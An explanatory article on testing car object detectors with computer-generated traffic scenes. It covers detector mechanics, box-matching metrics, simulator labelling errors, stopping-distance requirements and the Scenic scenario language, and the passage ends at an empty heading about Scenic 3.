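# Testing Car Detectors with Synthetic Scenes: Unusual Poses, Overlapping Vehicles, Distance and Light

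## What is synthetic-scene testing of a car detector?

Synthetic-scene testing checks a camera-based car detector on computer-generated pictures of traffic. A program places vehicles on a road and sets the camera, the time of day and the weather. A renderer, which is software that turns a three-dimensional description into a picture, produces the image, and the detector processes it as it would a photograph. Because the program placed every car, the tester knows where each one is and can check the detector's output without human labelling. Research groups began using the method in about 2017, mostly to find arrangements of traffic in which a detector misses a car, misplaces it or reports one that does not exist.

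### From an image to a set of boxes

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns bounding boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian) and a confidence score. A bounding box is an upright rectangle that marks where an object lies in the image. Several of the early tests used SqueezeDet, a small network for driving that Wu, Iandola and colleagues presented in *SqueezeDet* (2016). Its design is simple enough to trace a single image through.

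The network takes an image of 1242 by 375 pixels, the format of KITTI, a standard collection of labelled driving photographs from Germany. Layers of learned filters reduce the image to a coarse grid of features. At each grid point, the last layer starts from nine template rectangles, called anchors, and computes eight numbers for each: four that shift and stretch the anchor, one for confidence, and one probability each for car, cyclist and pedestrian. If an anchor has horizontal centre x̂ and width ŵ, and the network outputs δx and δw, the predicted box has horizontal centre x̂ + ŵ·δx and width ŵ·exp(δw). The same rule gives the vertical position and height. Nine boxes at each of 1,672 grid points make 15,048 candidates per image, most of which contain only road, sky or buildings.

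SqueezeDet uses a confidence score to sort the candidate boxes. Training pushes this score towards the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the IoU (intersection over union, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much two boxes overlap) between the predicted box and the true one. A low score can therefore mean that the box may not contain an object or that it fits the object badly. SqueezeDet multiplies the score by the highest class probability and keeps the 64 best candidates.

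Those 64 usually include several nearly identical boxes around the same car, because neighbouring anchors respond to the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It accepts the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until none is left. Because the procedure compares boxes in pairs, the work grows with the square of their number, which is why Wu and colleagues cut the list first. The cut lowered the network's recall (the share of real objects that it finds) from 91 percent with all 15,048 boxes to a little above 80 percent with 64. Suppression can also delete a correct box when one car is half behind another, because it treats overlapping boxes on two cars the same way as overlapping boxes on one.

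The network took up 7.9 megabytes and processed 57.2 images per second on a desktop graphics card, about twice the rate of an ordinary camera. On KITTI's cars, its average precision, a score out of 100 that combines missed and false detections, was 90.2 for the easy cases and 73.9 for the hard ones. Wu and colleagues also printed four examples of its errors. In the first three, it mistook a reflection in a window for a car, misclassified a cyclist, and drew a box too loose to count as a correct detection. In the fourth, it missed a car that was cut off by the edge of the picture and overlapped by other cars.

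### Why testers render their scenes

A camera car could take a long time to collect a thousand pictures of that last kind at midnight in the rain, and the tester would then have to pay people to draw the boxes. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which describes a programming language for traffic scenes, gives the car accident as the extreme case of a scene that is rare and dangerous but that a detector must still handle. A renderer produces such scenes on demand and supplies the ground truth (the correct boxes and classes) from the same data that produced the picture.

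Control is perhaps the larger gain, because a photographer on a real street can't change the weather and keep everything else the same. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) took their images from a video game. Each time they paused it, they could save up to five images of the same scene in different weather, with the cars and the camera in the same places. If a detector finds a car in the clear image but misses it in the rainy one, the weather setting is the only thing that changed.

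The drawback of synthetic scenes is that they are not photographs. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) measures how much this matters in training. A current detector, YOLO26m, trained only on 4,748 images from the driving simulator CARLA, reached a mean IoU of 0.538 between its boxes and the true ones on 500 real traffic images. The same network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, reached 0.799. Further training on 500 real traffic images raised the simulator-trained network to 0.888. COCO's size and variety may explain some of the gap between the first two scores, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to quantity alone. In testing, a detector trained on photographs may miss a rendered car because of how the renderer draws paint, glass or shadow, and the tester may then blame the car's position. This is one form of the sim-to-real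 gap, the difference between what a system does on simulated input and on the corresponding real input.

### The test loop

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) set out the procedure as a short algorithm in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, and later work has kept its outline. The tester first describes a family of scenes. In the paper's simplest example, the family is a cube whose three axes are the car's position from left to right, its distance, and the contrast of the image. The point (0, 0, 0) is a near car on the left at high contrast, and (1, 1, 1) is a far car on the right at low contrast. The program samples a point, generates the image, runs the detector on it, and stores the point, image and prediction together. It repeats these steps until it has found an error, reached its limit on images, or covered the space densely enough.

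The tester then compares the stored predictions with the ground truth. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with a true box is high enough. The tester can then compute recall, as well as precision, which is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object. The comparison also identifies the scenes on which the detector broke the stated requirement. The tester can add these failing scenes to the training data or vary them one feature at a time to find the cause.

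Dreossi and colleagues ran the loop on 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road. Their generator, crude by later standards, pasted a car onto a road background and shrank it towards the vanishing point to suggest distance. The stored points still showed a pattern that an average score would have hidden. SqueezeDet was confident and accurate in most positions but had a blind spot for cars partway along the road on the right. An early version of YOLO, another fast detector, became less confident and less accurate with distance and had a blind area on the far left. As Dreossi and colleagues point out, these findings are about one car on one background. Other combinations could move or remove the blind spots.

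Fremont and colleagues applied the same loop to fuller scenes. A short program describes a family of scenes, such as one to four cars on the road, each facing within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. A sampler draws specific scenes from the program, a game renders each at 1920 by 1200 pixels, and SqueezeDet receives a version reduced to 1248 by 384.

### A game, a simulator, a single object

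The game was Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V). Commercial games are one of three kinds of renderer in this literature, and they offer detailed streets and many vehicles that a research group could not afford to build. But GTA V is closed source and cannot import scene descriptions, so Fremont and colleagues wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to create each car and set the camera, clock and weather. This gave them 13 car models in any colour and 14 types of weather, but the cars kept the shapes the game's artists had given them.

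In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) gave the same limits (little control over the environment, little scripting, few sensors) as a reason to build an open simulator for driving research. CARLA runs on a commercial game engine. A Python program places the cameras and sets the traffic, light and weather, and the simulator returns images with the exact position and bounding box of every moving object. The first release had only two small towns, 16 vehicle models and 18 combinations of light and weather. Researchers still use CARLA. The test in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) uses 2,000 images from each of five forward cameras on a simulated car, with bounding boxes that the simulator generated automatically.

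The third kind leaves out the street. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered one object at a time, such as a school bus or a fire truck, against a plain background. They varied only the object's position and rotation, each set by three numbers. They kept the background plain because a network can sometimes name an object from its surroundings, and they wanted to know whether it recognised the object itself. They mainly tested an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, and used the detector YOLOv3 as a further check.

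Alcorn and colleagues tested whether the classifier was failing simply because images from such a bare renderer look unlike photographs. They rendered each object in 36 ordinary views, and the classifier named 83.2 percent of these correctly, against 77.5 percent for real photographs from ImageNet, the collection on which it was trained. The comparison favors the renders somewhat, because the researchers had used this evaluation to pick the best 30 of about 100 purchased 3D models, and because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include objects that are harder to recognize than buses. Still, it shows that the classifier could recognize rendered objects. *3DB* (2021) later offered a general framework for diagnosing vision models in a similar way, and reports that its findings in simulation predicted how models behaved in the physical world.

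### From training images to test images

Researchers first used images from GTA V to train car detectors, and later to test them. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues asked whether game images could replace hand-labelled photographs. Their plugins recorded the scene once per second while the game ran. The game's own boxes fitted loosely around the vehicles, so the researchers tightened them with two hidden layers of the image, one marking which pixels belong to vehicles and the other giving each pixel's distance. The distance layer let them separate a car from a truck partly hidden behind it.

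They trained Faster R-CNN, a leading detector of the time, on 10,000, 50,000 or 200,000 of these images. For comparison, they also trained it on 2,975 real photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. They then tested every version on all 7,481 labelled KITTI photographs, none of which was used in training. A predicted box counted as correct only if its IoU with the labelled box was at least 0.7. The scores are average precision, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

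| Training images | Easy cars | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from the game | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 from the game | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 200,000 from the game | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2,975 real (Cityscapes) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The main result was that a detector trained without any labelled street photographs beat one trained on real streets. The first row is equally important, because there the detector trained on game images did worse than the one trained on Cityscapes, despite having more than three times as many images. A single game image was therefore less useful for training than a single photograph. Johnson-Roberson and colleagues attribute this to the narrower range of light, colour and texture in the game. The real-image baseline was also small, and its boxes came from coarse outlines.

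The 10,000-image set is still a standard benchmark, now with Cityscapes as the real target and a looser IoU threshold of 0.5. In *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a detector trained only on the game images scores 48.9 out of 100 on real cars, while the same design trained on Cityscapes scores 75.9. In *Real-Time Source-Free Object Detection*, VCR, Gopal and colleagues (2026) start with a newer network that scores 56.5 and raise its score to 71.2 by adapting it to unlabeled real images. Better networks and methods have narrowed the gap, but detectors trained only on game images still score much lower than those trained on real ones.

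Synthetic-scene testing followed within a year of the first training results. The "Matrix" images were screenshots that a program took while the game's traffic drove around, so they contained whatever situations happened to arise. That was adequate for training, but testers want to choose the situation. Dreossi and colleagues, and then Fremont and colleagues, developed ways to do this. Fremont and colleagues also used the "Matrix" images as the training set in which they looked for gaps.

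### Detectors then and now

SqueezeDet and YOLOv3 (2018) are no longer current. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, sort current detectors into a few families. The YOLO line, which like SqueezeDet predicts all its boxes in one pass, has continued through YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLO11 to YOLO26. They describe it as the most widely deployed in industry. A second family descends from DETR, a transformer-based detector that predicts a set of objects directly, without anchors. Its fast members include RT-DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR. Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World look for whatever a written description specifies instead of using a fixed list of classes.

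Researchers still use older detector designs in driving studies. In *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger (2026) compared YOLOv5, from 2020, with Faster R-CNN, from 2015, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. They chose these two because both remain common and well understood.

Some newer detectors work without non-maximum suppression, which bears directly on old test results. Most convolutional detectors, including SqueezeDet, still rely on this step, but the DETR family does not use it and YOLO26 skips it by default. YOLO26 instead returns at most 300 boxes from a part of the network that learns to give one box per object. Without suppression, a detector can still miss a half-hidden car by failing to produce a box for it, but not because suppression deleted its box.

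## When has a detector failed on a scene?

A detector's box almost never matches the true box exactly, so the tester has to decide how close is close enough. The tester also makes several less visible decisions about which cars count. Changing any of these decisions can turn a passing scene into a failing one, even if the detector stays the same.

### Matching boxes and counting errors

The usual measure of closeness is IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The measure is stricter than it sounds. A box of the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to the right covers three quarters of the true box, but its IoU is only 0.75/1.25, or 0.6.

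*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard matching procedure. Each true box can match at most one predicted box, which must have the same class and an IoU above a threshold, usually 0.5. If several predicted boxes qualify, the one with the highest overlap is matched. A predicted box with a match is a true positive (TP), a predicted box without one is a false positive (FP), and a true box without a match is a false negative (FN). Precision is TP / (TP + FP), recall is TP / (TP + FN), and F1, which combines the two, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

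Suppose an image contains two cars. The near car's true box is 200 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right. The two boxes share 19,000 pixels and together cover 21,000, which gives an IoU of 0.90. The far car's true box is 100 by 60 pixels, and the detector's box is again the correct size but 25 pixels too far right. These boxes share 4,500 pixels and together cover 7,500, so the IoU is 0.60.

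| IoU threshold | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With an overlap threshold of 0.5, the detector finds both cars and makes no false detections. At 0.7 it finds only one, and its box for the far car counts as both a false detection and a missed car. Both thresholds are in common use. cvlibs' *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the official rules of the KITTI benchmark, sets 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

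Average precision (AP) also depends on the confidence scores. The tester sorts the predicted boxes from the whole test set by confidence, recomputes precision and recall after each one, and plots precision against recall. The tester then smooths the curve so that precision never rises as recall grows, and AP is the area under it. In the two-car image at a threshold of 0.7, AP is 0.5 if the near car's good box has the higher confidence, but 0.25 if the far car's misplaced box does. Mean average precision (mAP) is AP averaged over classes. Since the COCO benchmark, researchers have usually also averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

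### Missed, misplaced, surplus and misnamed

An F1 of 0.5 does not show what went wrong. A missed car is the hardest error to study from the detector's output, because there is no box to examine. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes a method for estimating the probability that a predicted box is wrong. The method has to count missed objects separately from that estimate.

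A misplaced box has the right class but fits badly, which Bolya and colleagues define as an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1, they treat the box as a phantom, meaning that the detector has reported an object where there is only background. A duplicate fits a real car well, but another box has already matched that car. Fremont and colleagues found a scene with a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle, that SqueezeDet reported as three cars, giving a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 33.3 percent.

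The remaining error is assigning the wrong class. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show a night photograph in which Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus. The box has an IoU of 0.917 with the train, and the confidence is 0.999, so neither number reveals the mistake. The tester partly decides whether such a confusion matters. Li and colleagues score predicted cars, buses and trucks together as vehicles, so a truck that the detector calls a car counts as correct.

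To find out which type of error lowers a detector's AP most, Bolya and colleagues correct every error of one type, recompute AP and record the rise. They start from the original output for each type, because accumulating the corrections would make the types corrected last look more important than they are.

### A verdict on a single scene

Benchmarks average over many images because their purpose is to rank detectors. Falsification is the search for an input on which a system breaks a stated requirement, so it needs a pass-or-fail result for each image. If a detector misses ten of the thousand cars in 500 two-car scenes, its recall is 99 percent, but that figure does not identify the scenes with missed cars, which are the ones falsification is meant to find.

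An average also depends on how the tester calculates it. Suppose a test set contains the scene with one car and three boxes, and a second scene with one car and one correct box. The mean of the two precisions is 0.67. If the tester pools the counts first, two of four boxes are correct and precision is 0.5. Li and colleagues pool their counts before computing F1. In images without vehicles, any false box gives an F1 of 0. If there is no box either, the formula becomes 0/0 and they exclude the case.

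A simple requirement for one scene is that, for every sufficiently visible car, the detector outputs at least one car box with an IoU of at least t. This gives a yes or a no. It also has a graded form:

margin = (minimum over cars of the best IoU that any predicted box reaches on that car) − t

The tester finds the best box for each car, then subtracts the threshold t from the worst result to get the margin. The detector has failed if the margin is negative. In the two-car image, the far car has the worst result, 0.60, so the detector passes at t = 0.5 with a margin of +0.10 and fails at t = 0.7 with a margin of −0.10.

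The graded form helps a tester decide how to change the scene next. Suppose they move one car sideways in steps of a metre, and the margin falls from 0.31 to 0.22 to 0.12. A pass/fail record would contain three identical passes, but the margins indicate that the detector is getting worse and that the next step should go the same way. The margin gives no such warning when the detector drops a box altogether. If no other box touches the car, the margin falls to −t at once and stays there however much harder the scene becomes. The tester can recover some of this warning by also recording the confidence of boxes that fell just short of the score threshold.

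This requirement catches cars without a good box, but not extra boxes. Fremont and colleagues' example of a single car with three boxes would pass because one of the boxes was correct. To catch phantom boxes, the tester must also require every predicted box to have an IoU of at least t with some car. To catch duplicates, the tester needs the one-to-one matching described above, which also prevents one large box from counting as a match for two heavily overlapping cars.

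Fremont and colleagues used a graded value of this kind for whole simulations. With VerifAI, a falsification toolkit, they tested a driving program in CARLA as it turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. The two cars always had to stay more than 5 metres apart, so the graded value was essentially the smallest distance between them during the run, minus 5. The program broke the rule in about 21 percent of 2,000 simulations on one map and 17 percent of 2,000 on another. Plots of the values showed that they depended mainly on the distance between the cars when the light changed. VerifAI can also use the values from earlier runs to choose the next one. The driving program had no camera or detector, so the percentages reflect its planning, not its perception.

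### Requirements over video

Some errors can be seen only by comparing successive frames. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, involving an Uber test vehicle. Several of the vehicle's sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the system did not classify her consistently, so it could not predict her path.

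One proposed temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing, can also refer to boxes and regions in an image. One requirementexpressed in it is that a newly detected object receives a class within one second and keeps it until it disappears. SqueezeDet breaks this rule on a short KITTI sequence, where it labels the same person a cyclist in the first frames and a pedestrian in the third. A tester who finds the rule too strict can instead require the right class in four frames out of five. Another requirement is that each detected car's box overlaps its earlier position by at least 10 percent of the area for at least three frames, which rules out boxes that jump across the image.

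Requirements like these need no ground truth, so a tester can apply them to unlabelled real video. But they check only whether detections are consistent, not whether they are correct. Both begin with a detected object, so a detector that never reports a certain parked car still satisfies them for that car. Some requirements in the full language are also very slow to check, but Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted part of it that a program can check in polynomial time.

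*PerceMon* (2021) presents a tool for checking requirements in a closely related logic while the system is running. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict directly from images how strongly each elementary condition holds, then computes a guaranteed bound for any formula that combines those conditions. On a pedestrian-crossing benchmark, its bounds over long time spans were up to four times tighter than those from a simpler method that predicts only the current state and reconstructs the history. The simpler method did better over short spans.

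How many bad frames count as a failure depends on the rest of the vehicle. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case with a stopped car ahead. One missed frame is harmless in that design. After nine misses in a row, the tracker, which carries detections from one frame to the next, loses the car, and another five in a row lead to a crash. Misses outside a defined region of interest do not count as hazardous.

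### Settings that create or hide failures

Before counting correct detections and errors, the tester discards predicted boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.25. If the detector finds a distant car with a confidence of 0.3, the detection counts as a true positive at their threshold, but at 0.5 it is discarded and the car counts as a miss. A lower threshold also lets in more false positives.

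Most benchmarks also exclude cars that are too small, too hidden or too far outside the image. KITTI's easy level includes only unobstructed cars whose boxes are at least 40 pixels tall, with at most 15 percent of the car cut off by the image edge. The moderate level lowers the minimum height to 25 pixels, includes partly hidden cars and allows up to 30 percent of the car to be cut off. The hard level has the same minimum height but includes cars that are difficult to see and allows up to 50 percent to be cut off. Predicted boxes below the minimum height do not count as false positives.

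A minimum height in pixels is in effect a maximum distance. *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator* (Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl, 2025) uses a simulated camera with a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of 640 pixels. A car 1.5 metres tall and d metres away appears 640 × 1.5 / d pixels tall, which is 40 pixels at 24 metres and 25 pixels at about 38 metres. Under KITTI's rules, failing to detect the car beyond about 38 metres would not count as a miss.

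The true box for a partly hidden car can reasonably enclose either the whole car, including the part behind another vehicle, or only the visible part. Suppose a van hides 40 percent of a car's width and the detector draws a perfect box around the rest. The IoU is 1 when measured against the visible part but 0.6 when measured against the whole car. An IoU of 0.6 passes at a threshold of 0.5 and fails at 0.7. With whole-car boxes and a threshold of 0.7, a detector that outlines visible parts perfectly would fail on every car with more than 30 percent of its width hidden. The robot simulator Gazebo offers both kinds of box, as its source file *BoundingBoxCamera.hh* shows. CARLA's documented method produces whole-car boxes, so a tester has to check which kind the detector was trained on.

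The definition of "hidden" matters as well. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* divides its test vehicles into 2,797 fully visible, 3,701 occluded and 610 truncated ones, using overlap between true boxes as the sign of occlusion. Overlap is easy to compute but does not measure how much of a car is out of sight. The final evaluation covers only vehicles that the detector found. That makes sense for a study of localization accuracy, but the error figures exclude every miss, so they are not a measure of safety.

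### When the simulator's boxes are wrong

A simulator stores the position of every car, but it doesn't automatically record which cars are visible to the camera. *nuCarla* (2025) notes that CARLA's ordinary camera does not output a list of the vehicles in its view, so a tester who labels every vehicle in the scene will label some that don't appear in the image.

Chaar and colleagues show "ghost" boxes around cars that stand behind buildings. If such a box stays in the ground truth, the tester records a miss that no detector could have avoided. They also found cars partly outside the view whose boxes spread over much of the image. To filter out faulty boxes, they compare each one with the image from a second virtual camera that colours every pixel by class. They keep a box only if at least 10 percent of its pixels have the right class, or at least 50 percent if the box covers more than 70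 percent of the image. The colours mark classes, not individual vehicles, so the box of a car completely hidden behind another car can still pass because the front car's pixels count towards it. The *nuCarla* dataset avoids this with a camera that gives each object its own pixel value.

CARLA's own tutorial, *Bounding boxes*, has related gaps. It makes a car's flat box by projecting the eight corners of the car's three-dimensional box into the image and taking the outermost points. The car's body does not fill those corners, so the flat box is often looser than a box around the car's pixels. The example code skips vehicles more than 50 metres away, and its export step drops any box that crosses the edge of the image. If a detector correctly reports one of these cars, the detection counts as a false positive. The tutorial notes that it does not account for overlapping boxes.

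*Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) reports two more faults in CARLA 0.9.15, found while generating data for laser scanners. Some vehicle models have boxes of the wrong size, and vehicles built into the map have no boxes. Human labels also differ systematically from the simulator's boxes. Marcus and colleagues shrank the simulator's boxes to imitate the labels in KITTI, and confirmed that this kind of adjustment is crucial for high precision on real data.

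Distances can also be wrong if the tester derives them from boxes. In *Instance Segmentation in CARLA*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues examined a method that takes the median distance of all pedestrian pixels inside a pedestrian's box. One half-hidden pedestrian stood 36 metres away, but the method returned about 15 metres because another pedestrian at that distance filled most of the box. Taking the mean instead gave about 25 metres. The same error can occur with cars in a queue, and the tester would then record a missed distant car as a miss at short range, which looks much more serious.

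### Failure as stopping too late

An IoU threshold is not directly tied to what the vehicle must do. A study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), starts from the driving task instead. A vehicle approaches a stop sign, and the detectors have to recognise the sign in time for the vehicle to stop in front of it.

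The stopping distance is the reaction distance plus the braking distance. At a speed of s kilometres per hour and a reaction time of r seconds, the vehicle covers s·r/3.6 metres before it starts to brake. Braking takes another s²/(250f) metres, where f is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. The 250 is a rounded constant that combines gravity with the conversion from kilometres per hour. At 30 miles per hour (48.29 km/h) and r = 1 second, the reaction distance is 13.4 metres. On dry asphalt, with f = 0.75, braking adds 12.4 metres, for a total of 25.84 metres. On wet asphalt, with f = 0.25, the braking distance triples and the total is 50.72 metres.

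Vassilev and colleagues ran five detectors on each simulated approach and averaged their confidence in the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The average must reach 0.75 before the vehicle comes within the stopping distance. It also counts as a failure if the average later drops below 0.75, since the vehicle might stop braking. They describe 0.75 as a choice for this scenario, not a general safety standard. The rule does not use IoU, so a confident box in the wrong place would pass.

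The simulations use a single stopping distance, 25.55 metres for a dry road, even in heavy rain. Keeping it fixed isolates the effect of weather on recognition. Fog and low light do the most harm. The fixed distance also makes the simulations a lenient safety test, because a wet road can require almost twice the distance by the study's own formula.

The rule also applies to a stationary car in the lane ahead, but there it conflicts with the usual limits on which cars count. Through the 1,280-pixel camera described above, a car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 50.72 metres is about 19 pixels tall. KITTI's rules would exclude it as too small, and the code in CARLA's tutorial would give it no true box because it is more than 50 metres away. A tester who wants to know whether a vehicle can stop on a wet road has to change both limits before running the first scene.

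## How are test scenes written, sampled and searched?

In Scenic, a language developed by Fremont and colleagues, a tester writes a scenario program that states what must hold in every scene and leaves the rest to chance. A sampler then draws as many scenes from the program as the tester wants. Fremont and colleagues point out that if the position and heading of 12 cars were drawn entirely at random, some would face sideways or backwards and some would occupy the same space. Placing each car by hand avoids this, but it is slow and covers only the arrangements the tester has already thought of.

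### Scenes as short programs

This small program, in the syntax of Scenic 2, describes two cars side by side ahead of the camera on a straight road:

```
ego = Car
taxi = Car offset by (0, Range(15, 25))
Car left of taxi by 0.5
require (distance to taxi) < 20
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera, which must be named `ego`. It gives no position, so Scenic uses the defaults of the class `Car`, which place the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The second line puts another car, the taxi, straight ahead at a distance drawn uniformly between 15 and 25 metres. The third adds a car to the taxi's left, with half a metre between their sides. The last line is a hard constraint that discards every scene in which the taxi is 20 metres away or more. About half the draws remain, with the taxi's distance uniform between 15 and 20 metres.

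Regions and vector fields describe the place itself. A region is a set of points, such as `road` or `curb`. A vector field assigns a direction to every point, and `roadDirection` gives the direction of traffic. If a tester writes `facing Range(-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection`, the car will face within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic, even on a bend. Without `relative to roadDirection`, it would face within 5 degrees of north.

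Phrases such as `left of taxi by 0.5` can appear in any order, because Scenic works out which values depend on which. The third car's centre depends on its width, which depends on its randomly chosen model, so Scenic draws the model first, looks up the width and then computes the centre. If the dependencies are circular, it reports an error.

A tester can also soften a constraint by writing `require[0.9]`, which enforces a condition with a probability of 90 percent. This is useful for training sets that should contain mostly one kind of scene. The `mutate` command adds small random changes to positions and headings, which turns one known scene into many near copies.

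Constraints are most useful for describing rare situations. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) includes a program that generates scenes of a car cutting across a striped traffic island. The program picks a random visible spot on the island and turns the car by up to 90 degrees from the camera car's heading. Four `require` lines then keep only the scenes in which the whole car is in view, in the right half of the picture, at least 5 metres away and at most 20.

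Scenic automatically requires all objects in every program to lie inside the permitted area, not intersect one another, and be visible from `ego`. In Scenic 2, an object counts as visible if any part of its rectangular outline falls inside the field of view, even if something else stands in between. The cars in the GTA V experiments have a field of view 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep.

### Drawing a scene

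To sample a scene, Scenic runs the program with fresh random values and checks all the requirements. If one fails, it discards the whole scene and starts again. This rejection sampling gives exactly the distribution that the program defines, because the surviving scenes keep their relative probabilities. However, a program with strict requirements can reject nearly every scene, and one whose requirements can't all be met at once will run forever. Fremont and colleagues found that all the reasonable programs they tried needed at most several hundred attempts, which took a few seconds. Rejected scenes take little computation because Scenic checks the requirements before rendering.

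Scenic also reduces the waste by pruning, which removes unworkable positions before the draw. The centre of a car 1.8 metres wide cannot lie within 0.9 metres of the road's edge, so on a road 7 metres wide only the middle 5.2 metres remain. If a program requires two cars to face each other no more than 30 metres apart, Scenic can drop every stretch of road without opposing traffic within that distance. If it requires three lanes of cars, Scenic can drop isolated narrow roads. Pruning never removes a position that could lead to a valid scene, and it could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more. The sampler can analyse the geometry in advance because Scenic does not allow a static program to branch on a random value.

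### A program for partly hidden cars

Fremont and colleagues' program for overlapping cars has five statements.

1. `wiggle = Range(-10 deg, 10 deg)` defines a random angle of up to 10 degrees to either side.
2. `ego = Car with roadDeviation wiggle` puts the camera car at a random point on the road and turns it by that angle from the direction of traffic.
3. `c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` puts the first car anywhere in the camera's view. `resample` draws a new angle. Without it, both cars would deviate from the road by the same amount.
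4. `leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)` chooses a side, each with equal probability, and a sideways shift of 1.25 to 2.75 metres.
5. `Car beyond c by (leftRight, Range(4, 10))` puts the second car 4 to 10 metres behind the first, with the chosen shift. The statement ends with another `resample(wiggle)` for its heading.

The term `beyond` places the second car farther along the line of sight from the camera to the first car, not farther along the road, so it appears behind the first car in the image even if the road bends or the first car is near the edge of the view.

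Similar triangles give the fraction of the second car that the first one hides. Suppose both cars are flat panels 1.8 metres wide and square to the camera. The first is 20 metres straight ahead, so its edges lie 0.9 metres to either side of the central line of sight. Lines of sight past those edges spread with distance, so at 24 metres the first car blocks a strip that reaches 0.9 × 24/20 = 1.08 metres to each side. A second car at that distance, shifted 1.25 metres to one side, extends from 0.35 to 2.15 metres. The first car hides the part between 0.35 and 1.08 metres, which is 0.73 metres, or about 40 percent of the second car's width. If the second car is instead 7 metres beyond the first and 2 metres to the side, the blocked strip reaches 1.215 metres and the car begins at 1.10, so only about 6 percent is hidden.

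For a first car D metres away, and a second car b metres beyond it and a metres aside, the general rule is:

hidden share = 1 + b/(2D) − a/1.8, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

The formula shows that the program does not always produce overlapping cars. With the first car at 20 metres, a shift of more than about 2 to 2.25 metres leaves the second car entirely in view, and roughly two fifths of the draws have such a shift. Turned cars overlap more often because part of their side is also visible. A car 4.5 metres long, turned 10 degrees from the line of sight, appears about 2.5 metres wide.

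At the other extreme, the formula reaches 100 percent if the first car is 7 metres away and the second is 10 metres beyond it and 1.25 metres to the side. Scenic 2 would accept that scene because the second car lies within the field of view. The ground truth would contain a car that no detector could find, like the "ghost" boxes that Chaar and colleagues found in CARLA.

The built-in rules also affect which pairs appear. Scenic measures gaps from centre to centre, so two 4.5-metre cars that both face away from the camera would intersect at a gap of 4 metres and a shift of 1.25 metres, and the sampler rejects that scene. The closest pair it accepts at that shift has a gap of 4.5 metres, with 42 percent of the second car hidden. Each car must also lie at least partly within 30 metres, so the program never tests overlap at long range unless the tester raises the limit.

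### From the sampler to the game

The GTA V plugin then builds each sampled scene in the game. Kim and colleagues list 14 available car models and Fremont and colleagues list 13, so the set varies slightly between studies.

The game does not provide a map of its roads, so Fremont and colleagues made one from a bird's-eye picture of the game world. They converted the picture to black and white, which left the roads white, and used edge detection to find the curbs. For each point on a curb, they found the nearest curb point across the road and assumed that traffic flows at right angles to the line between the two. Errors in the map put cars on pavements or central reservations in some scenes, and the researchers had to remove those images by hand. Such filtering changes the distribution of scenes in ways that are not written into the program.

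The image changes shape before it reaches the detector. A plain resize from the game's 1920 by 1200 pixels to SqueezeDet's 1248 by 384 multiplies widths by 0.65 but heights by only 0.32, so a car comes out about twice as wide, relative to its height, as in the original. A detector trained on images with the same distortion can learn it, but for one trained on ordinary photographs, the distortion would be another difference between the test images and real street scenes.

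Simulators built for research avoid the map problem because Scenic can load their road networks from a standard file. Fremont and colleagues ran the same program in CARLA and in LGSVL, another driving simulator, without changing it. To connect a new simulator, a developer writes a small library that describes its objects and roads, and a layer that translates each scene into the simulator's format.

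### Solid shapes and true visibility in Scenic 3

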